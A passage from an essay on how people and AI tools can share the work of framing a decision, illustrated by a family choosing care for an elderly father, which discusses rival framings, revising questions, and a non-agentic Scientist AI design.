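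### Dividing the work between people and tools

The simplest remedy is for people to frame the question and tools to answer it. Nearly all the general understanding then has to come from the person, who may not have it. Even a very narrow tool can help a little, without choosing any subquestions, by warning that the list of subquestions is probably incomplete. The list still reflects the values of whoever writes it, and the father's wishes are considered only if his daughter asks about them.

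This division is hard to keep up in practice. A question such as "Which of these outcomes matter to you?" already suggests what might matter, and the analysts in the farming study usually adopted the agent's choices without noticing its influence. The daughter could protect herself a little by writing her own list before she looks at the tool's. Sabbah and Li (2025), in *When humans and large language models collaborate, problem-finding illuminates*, favour a closer collaboration, because people tend to look for evidence of what they already believe and to reach for solutions too early. They argue that people can use language models to widen the search and find other ways to see the problem, while keeping the final judgment themselves. Their paper is conceptual, with two case studies as illustrations, so it explains how this might work but provides little evidence that it does.

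People could instead run several rival framings side by side. James Evans reports experiments on this in the strategy debate collected by Chatterji and colleagues. Users who received a single credible recommendation from an AI system tended to accept it and felt confident, but they were poor at telling true new information from false. They did much better with AI systems that openly leaned towards or against their opinion, although their confidence fell. When they were presented with opposing arguments from two systems, one on each side of their own view, they judged better and had a more accurate sense of how reliable their judgments were.

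These tasks had correct answers, so the experiments don't show that rival framings lead to better moral decisions. They do suggest that people think harder when they can see a disagreement. Someone still has to find framings that differ in ways that matter to the decision. Five briefs from the same model may vary in wording and all omit the hospital stay. The user also has to combine the answers, which is difficult when the questions don't correspond to one another. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introduction to the journal issue, describes an experiment in which using a language model led people to consider more aspects of a strategic problem in less depth, without improving their foresight.

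Using rival framings brings in the values of everyone who supplies one, so choosing whom to ask matters more than choosing the software. The old man, his daughter and her brother could each list what they want to know, and an AI tool could answer the questions on all three lists. Before AI, this would have meant paying for much more of a geriatrician's time. Now that answers are cheap, it is practical to keep a question even if only one person thinks it matters.

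The remaining remedy is to revise the framing as answers come in. This fits Simon's account of the architect best, and both Forethought and Elicit partly allow it, since a user can change the assumptions or inspect the plan. But somebody has to notice when an answer has changed the problem, which requires understanding the whole problem at every round. A general model might remind the daughter of her brother's spare room at the right moment, but only if it has information about the room.

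This remedy also conflicts with the limits meant to keep the tool safe. Bengio and colleagues want the Scientist AI to treat every query with no memory of earlier ones. They note that feeding its answers and new observations back into the next query would turn it into an agent. A system that reads its own results and decides what to ask next has exactly this feedback. Either a person has to read each answer and choose the next question, or a scaffold does so in pursuit of a goal that someone has written down in advance. If a person chooses, the values can change along with the questions. The daughter might begin by worrying about falls and discover, after talking with her father, that she minds his loneliness more. A scaffold with the goal of minimising falls would go on refining its estimate of the fall risk.

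Revising the questions also lets people steer towards the answer they want, usually without meaning to. If the daughter already hopes that her father will move, she may reopen the list of questions whenever an answer favours the flat and stop as soon as one favours the home. A tool could help without much general understanding by recording when she changed the questions and which answer she had just read.
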